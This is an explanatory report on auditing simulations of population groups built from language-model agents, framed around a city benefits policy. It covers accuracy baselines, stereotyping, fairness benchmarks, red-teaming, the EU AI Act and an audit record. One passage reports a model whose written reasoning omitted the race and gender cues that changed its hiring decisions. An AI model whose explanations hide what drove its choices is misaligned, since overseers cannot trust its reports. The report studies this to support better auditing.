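Auditors can learn little from a model's accuracy until they know how well a simple guess would do. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only tied with it. On World Values Survey questions in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when asked for a single answer.

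When Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked the same models for probabilities, the models' answers to the American questions were close to the real overall distribution. But a company that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers to find the group with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of these mistakes are probably due to chance, since the samples of agents were small, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the largest errors. On whether government should do more to provide for people, real education groups differed by less than five points, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

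Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, reports a better result with a different method. The model starts from the national result for a question and predicts how far a group departs from it, rather than simulating individual people. It was trained on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries. In a test on 382 real differences between a group and its country, it predicted the direction correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on each group's past departures. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given the same information, did about as well as Imam's model.

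Part of the advantage may come from starting with the national figure. On a separate set of questions, giving every group its country's result would have put 5.6% of answers in the wrong place, compared with 4.5% for Imam's model. Most groups evidently answer much like everyone else, so a simulation that exaggerates their differences can do worse than one that ignores groups.

Imam, who founded the company that sells the system, does not disclose the training sources, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The model was also less accurate than the two Claude models on questions that were not in its training data, and the city's question about appeals is new. A general-purpose model that predicts how each group differs from a citywide survey result might therefore suit the city better than either 10,000 agents or Imam's system.

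In a simulation of a planned metro closure, Imam's model predicted that 11.8% of affected riders would change their behaviour when it started from a standard transport estimate, and 45% when it had no starting estimate. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows the right figure. Imam recorded a digital fingerprint of the first forecast to prove that nobody altered it before the results came in. The city could do the same with its forecast of appeals.

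### Pairing agents with the people they represent

Some faults show up only when a person and that person's agent answer the same questions. If half the group's members and half its agents would appeal, the totals match even if every agent that would appeal represents someone who wouldn't. The city would then offer its help to the wrong residents.

The city can test for this with the 660 members of the group it already plans to survey. It could build agents for 200 of them from half of their answers, have the agents predict the other half, and question the same people again two weeks later. It would then know how well the agents predict each person's answers, how well a lookup table predicts them, and how consistently people answer.

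The city can also use paired answers to correct the simulation, which is partly why Rothschild and colleagues recommend including at least some human respondents. In the simplest version, the city adds the average difference between the paired people and their agents to the agents' overall result. If 20% of all agents would appeal, and the appeal rate among the 200 people is 30 points higher than among their own agents, the corrected figure is 50%.

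The correction removes the bias, but the agents may add nothing. Its standard error is

√( (v_h + v_a − 2c) / n )

where v_h and v_a are the variances of the people's and the agents' answers, c is their covariance (how far they vary together), and n is the number of pairs. If the agents' answers are unrelated to those of the people they represent, this comes to √((0.25 + 0.16) / 200), or 4.5 points. The 200 human answers alone would give 3.5 points. The agents would improve on the survey only if the correlation between their answers and people's were above 0.4. A statistician can give weak agents less weight, down to none at all, in which case the city has simply done a survey.

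### Stereotypes that improve the score

Accuracy scores can favor a generator that stereotypes. Suppose 70% of the group's members have incomes low enough to qualify for the benefit. A generator that gives every member a low income will be correct for 70% of them. A generator that gives low incomes to a random 70% will have the correct mix, but it will be correct for only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Anyone choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the generator that gives everyone a low income, so the city also needs to check the distribution of incomes.

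An overall accuracy score also hides errors about a small group, just as an overall head count does. If the agents were 30 points less accurate for the group than for everyone else, the city's score would fall by only 1.2 points. Existing human data often includes too few people from a small group to check the agents' accuracy for it. In one of the experiments that Chidichimo and colleagues used, only one of 400 combinations of question and demographic group had enough respondents to check.

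Finally, survey scores cover only the answers, not the reasons behind them. An agent might correctly predict that a woman in the group wouldn't appeal, but explain that she leaves such matters to her husband. If the woman would say that she had missed the deadline, the agent's answer would still be scored as correct. A city that believed the agent's reason might address its campaign to husbands when the solution was to print the deadline in larger type.

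## How model evaluation practice bears on the decision to release

The city's auditors have compared the agents with their limits, but someone still has to decide whether officials may use the simulation. People who release AI models and automated hiring tools face a similar choice, and they rely mostly on benchmarks, bias audits, red-teaming and published documentation. The city can borrow from each, though none fits a simulation exactly.

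### A fixed test that anyone can repeat

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so anyone can rerun it and compare results. Morla and colleagues designed AgentFairBench for models that make decisions about people. A model reads about a job applicant, a borrower or a patient and decides whether to advance, approve or escalate the case. The benchmark leaves race and gender out of the descriptions and repeats each one with six kinds of name, typical of White, Black and Hispanic men and women in the United States. Any consistent difference in the decisions must therefore come from the name and what it suggests.

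Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models and report results for 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. The groups differed significantly in four combinations, all in hiring, where applicants with names typical of White men scored lowest by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. None of the four differences was significant until the researchers increased the number of applicants from 12 to 24, so a small benchmark that finds no significant difference may simply be too small to detect one.

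The researchers keep some of the descriptions secret so that developers can't train a model to pass. They also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret set so that outsiders can tell if anyone swaps it. The city could also hide some of its test situations from the people who repair the generator.

AgentFairBench's aim doesn't transfer to the city's agents, because it rewards a model for ignoring names, whereas those agents should differ wherever real residents do. Fixed tasks may also be a poor match for the real decision. A clinician who reviewed the patient cases rejected three that the researchers had labelled as clear refusals, because triage sets the order of treatment and doesn't turn patients away. Morla and colleagues call passing the benchmark "necessary-not-sufficient" and warn against citing a pass as clearance to deploy.

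### Bias that appears only in a realistic setting

Morla and colleagues also cite an experiment that gives reason to worry about testing agents with short, artificial questions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job candidates who differed only in apparent race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

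| What the model received | Gap between Black and White candidates |
|---|---|
| A simple prompt, with a yes or no answer | Close to zero |
| The same, plus a description of the company Meta | 6 to 9 points |
| The company description, with reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap returns |

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but removing it made little difference. The models' explanations did not help explain the gap either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

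Newer models have replaced all of these, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. The method still gives the city good reason to test its agents with the actual letter, form and deadline that residents would receive. Agents might answer "Would you appeal?" realistically but behave like stereotypes when they have to read a two-page letter first.

### Why an accurate simulation can fail a hiring rule

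New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, with public results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to look for discrimination in hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Suppose the city treats keeping one's benefits as being selected. In the earlier example, 40% of the group and 90% of everyone else would lose nothing, so the impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44. The simulation fails badly, but the fault is in the policy, and an accurate simulation should reveal it. If the generator had removed the link between group membership and income, 88% of both groups would lose nothing, and the simulation would pass with a ratio of 1 without showing the harm.

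The rule suits simulations poorly because they allocate nothing directly, whereas a hiring tool gives or denies people jobs. The rule also ignores chance. In the one combination where AgentFairBench found a ratio below 0.8, the model advanced 50.0% of applicants with names typical of White men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. With 24 applicants considered twice each, the gap is seven decisions out of 48. The city should copy the audit routine rather than the rule, by setting a limit in advance, publishing the results for each group and repeating the audit every year.

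### Searching for failures and writing them down

Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, can involve far more people than a panel. Park and colleagues, who studied AI assistance for people auditing a shopping chatbot, mention a public event where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots. They also note that ordinary users find failures that experts overlook.

The city could ask claimants and advisers to invent situations that might break its agents. For example, a claimant might give an agent a letter in a language it isn't supposed to be able to read and see whether it still appeals on time. A chatbot has failed if it explains how to commit a crime even once, but one strange agent may just resemble a strange resident, so the auditors would need to count how often the failure occurs before calling it a fault in the population of agents.

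Professionals told Park and colleagues that, besides a list of failures, they needed to know which areas the testers had covered and whether an attack still worked after a repair. The city should therefore save the profile, question and model version behind every failure. It should also consider that searching for demeaning portrayals of one's own group can be upsetting.

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended users and how its performance varies between groups of people. Batzner and colleagues adapted this idea for synthetic profiles. Their checklist covers the task, the population, the data source, how realistic the setting is, whether others can repeat the work, and how far its results apply.

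Published studies omit much of this information. Of the 63 that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, about a third reused an existing collection of profiles unchanged, and 60% tested agents in settings unlike real use. Thirteen gave no link to supplementary material, and some links in the others led only to a few sample profiles. None explained how the researchers' backgrounds might have shaped the profiles. A checklist makes such gaps visible, but it has no pass mark, so a developer could complete every line and still release a population with 220 agents from the group instead of 400.

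### What older simulations can teach

In traditional agent-based models, which long predate language models, a programmer writes each agent's rules, such as when a household moves to another district. Modellers distinguish verification, which checks that the program does what its designers intended, from validation, which checks that the result resembles the real world. If the designers set a mistaken target of 220 agents from the group, a generator that met it would pass verification but fail validation.

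Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations that use language models and found that researchers still don't validate them enough. They argue that language models may make the problem worse. A modeller can read a written rule and change one number in it, but nobody can do that with a language model's reasons for a choice.

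Some useful habits carry over from model evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes earlier work that compared both individual behaviour and overall patterns in a simulated social network with real data. Other modellers systematically vary the wording of the prompt to see whether the result holds. If ten reasonable wordings gave appeal rates between 15% and 60% for the group, the city would have no usable forecast, even if the average happened to match its survey.

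### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The city may not have to audit its agents. The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the law's list of stand-alone high-risk uses is exhaustive, and whether a system is on it depends on the system's intended purpose. One listed use is evaluating whether a natural person (a human being, not a company) is eligible for essential public benefits. The city's agents are not people, and its simulation is not used to decide anyone's claim, so its forecast probably falls outside the list.

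That would change if the city used the simulation in decisions about individuals. It already plans to build agents for 200 real residents to test accuracy. If officials used those agents' answers to decide who keeps a benefit, the system would very likely be high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, several linked AI systems count as one when their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and adding a human reviewer is not enough to avoid the classification. A political campaign that tests its messages on agents is harder to classify, because the high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections.

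Even then, the EU AI Act's duties for listed uses don't start until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The same amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), may help auditors in the meantime. It extends the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which now also covers systems that are not high-risk, but only where the data are strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A European city could need this legal basis to ask residents about their ethnicity or disability.

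### Choosing a repair and testing again

When a check fails, the city can correct each group's share, build profiles from real respondents, change the prompt, limit the simulation to groups that passed, or not use it. Each repair can cause new problems.

The city can correct the shares by generating the missing agents or giving each existing one more weight, but neither changes what the agents are like. In the table, 90% of the group's agents distrust officials, compared with 45% of its real members.

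| | Members of the group | Members who distrust officials |
|---|---|---|
| Real city, scaled to 10,000 | 400 | 180 |
| First simulation | 220 | 198 |
| After correcting only the count | 400 | 360 |

In the first simulation, two errors nearly cancelled out. Correcting one of them nearly doubled the number of distrustful agents, which made the simulation worse in a way that another head count would not show. Weighting also can't add people who are missing from the simulation, so if none of the group's agents is disabled, no weight will produce 60 disabled agents.

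Real respondents' answers reduce stereotyping more than invented life stories do, but HAG showed that matching respondents run out quickly as profiles become more detailed. Accurate agents can also be misused, a risk auditors rarely consider. Luo and colleagues point out that a good simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services or find the harshest way to enforce deportations. The city should decide who may use the agents, and for what, before it repairs them.

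**Changing the prompt** is the easiest repair and the least reliable. Instructions against bias fail in realistic settings, and they can also overcorrect. For example, they led GPT-4 to generate too many female and Black patients.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers measured the average difference between the activations for, say, Black and White candidates, which gives a direction u. They then moved every activation v to a midpoint b along that direction:

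v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

After the edit, the model could no longer easily distinguish the groups. Gaps in interview rates usually fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for one model and 3.7 for another. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give. It also suits hiring better than simulation, because it would probably erase real differences between groups along with the stereotypes.

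The city can restrict its use of the results to groups whose simulated agents passed the audit. This is honest, but the policy may hurt the excluded groups most, so the city needs other evidence about them. If it can't get any, it should not use the simulation to decide the policy.

After any repair or change of model, the auditors should repeat every check, including those the agents passed before. The model can change without notice. In part of their study, Morla and colleagues could record only the type of model that answered, because the service didn't report the exact version. Even a fixed version can give different answers to the same request. When they sent one request three times to a model on their own computer, with randomness turned off, they got two different decisions.

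Auditors can't tell a real change from noise with a single run. For a test like theirs, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 cases with three repeats each, which takes about as many requests as 50 cases with two. Auditors should also test their own software. An error in an earlier version of the AgentFairBench analysis discarded two thirds of one model's data and produced a nearly significant result, which disappeared when the researchers fixed the error. They also ran the software on data with a known bias, which is a simple way to check that it can detect bias.

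### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Fixing a simulation's technical problems leaves open who gets to approve it. Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions: not treating simulations of marginalised people as neutral technical results, not simulating a population without its participation, and not simulating without accountability.

One concern is that after the decision, a simulated figure that enters the official record can become the baseline for later models, even if its makers called it provisional. Better data would not remove this risk.

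They use "participation" to mean that members of the group should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model, compare the results with their own experience, and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation. The city's panel would not meet this standard if it only read finished profiles. If members of the group had joined earlier, they might have pointed out that people who care for a parent often miss appeal deadlines, which no reviewer can learn from a profile that doesn't mention caregiving.

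For accountability, the record should name who made each important choice, and whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish development and deployment reports that explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, why the validation was sufficient and who should interpret the results. Unlike a static model card, these reports would be updated with each use and include failures.

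A full audit takes money and the time of community organisations that may have little to spare. There is a good case for lighter rules when agents only suggest questions to ask real people, as GovTech Singapore intends with Echo, because a bad suggestion wastes part of a focus group, and a full audit could cost more than the focus group. Luo and colleagues' restriction on simulating marginalised groups applies to "significant roles" in policy decisions.

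But the exception is easy to abuse, because exploratory figures can end up in a press release. Missing groups also do harm at this stage, because there are no agents representing them to suggest questions. A sensible minimum for exploratory work would be to count the groups, label the output as synthetic and keep percentages out of anything shared outside the team.

### An audit record for the city

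The city's simulation will influence real spending, so it needs a full record. In this example, before running the agents, the auditors set the limits for distrust and appeals at five points above and below the survey results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Set the size of the hardship fund and the number of appeal advisers |
| Population | 10,000 agents, each representing 50 adults |
| Reference data | Latest census; survey of 660 members of the group and a similar number of other residents |
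| System | Exact model version, prompts, profiles and generator saved |
| Auditor | A university statistician who reports to the council, not to the benefits department |
| Participation | Local organisations helped choose the scenarios, received the results in plain language and had four weeks to object |
| Panel | Two of the three members from the group objected to life stories in which relatives speak to officials for the agent. The pattern appeared in 31% of the group's profiles and 6% of others, with no evidence to support it. Developers removed it, and the auditor repeated every check. |

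| Check | Limit | First run | Final run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents from the group | 380 to 420 | 220 | 400 | Pass |
| Disabled agents from the group | 57 to 63 | 0 | 60 | Pass |
| Group's agents with qualifying incomes | 66.5% to 73.5% | 71% | 70% | Pass |
| Group's agents who distrust officials | 40% to 50% | 90% | 48% | Pass |
| Group's agents who would appeal | 45% to 55% | 20% | 38% | Fail |
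| Other agents who would appeal | 60% to 70% | 80% | 67% | Pass |
| Non-binary agents | No reference data | Not tested | Not tested | No separate results |

Approval is limited to the hardship fund. The fund's size depends on how many people belong to the group and how many have qualifying incomes, and both figures are within their limits. The council may plan for 12,000 members of the group to lose benefits.

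The council may not use the agents to forecast the group's appeals. The agents' 38% appeal rate implies 4,560 appeals, while the survey implies about 6,000, with a range of roughly 5,500 to 6,500 after allowing for the margin of error. The city will base its hiring of advisers on the survey. The survey included only about 100 disabled members of the group, so its margin of error for them is about ten points, and the city will interview more of them before deciding what help they need. This approval ends after 12 months, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the prompts, the profiles or the benefit rules.
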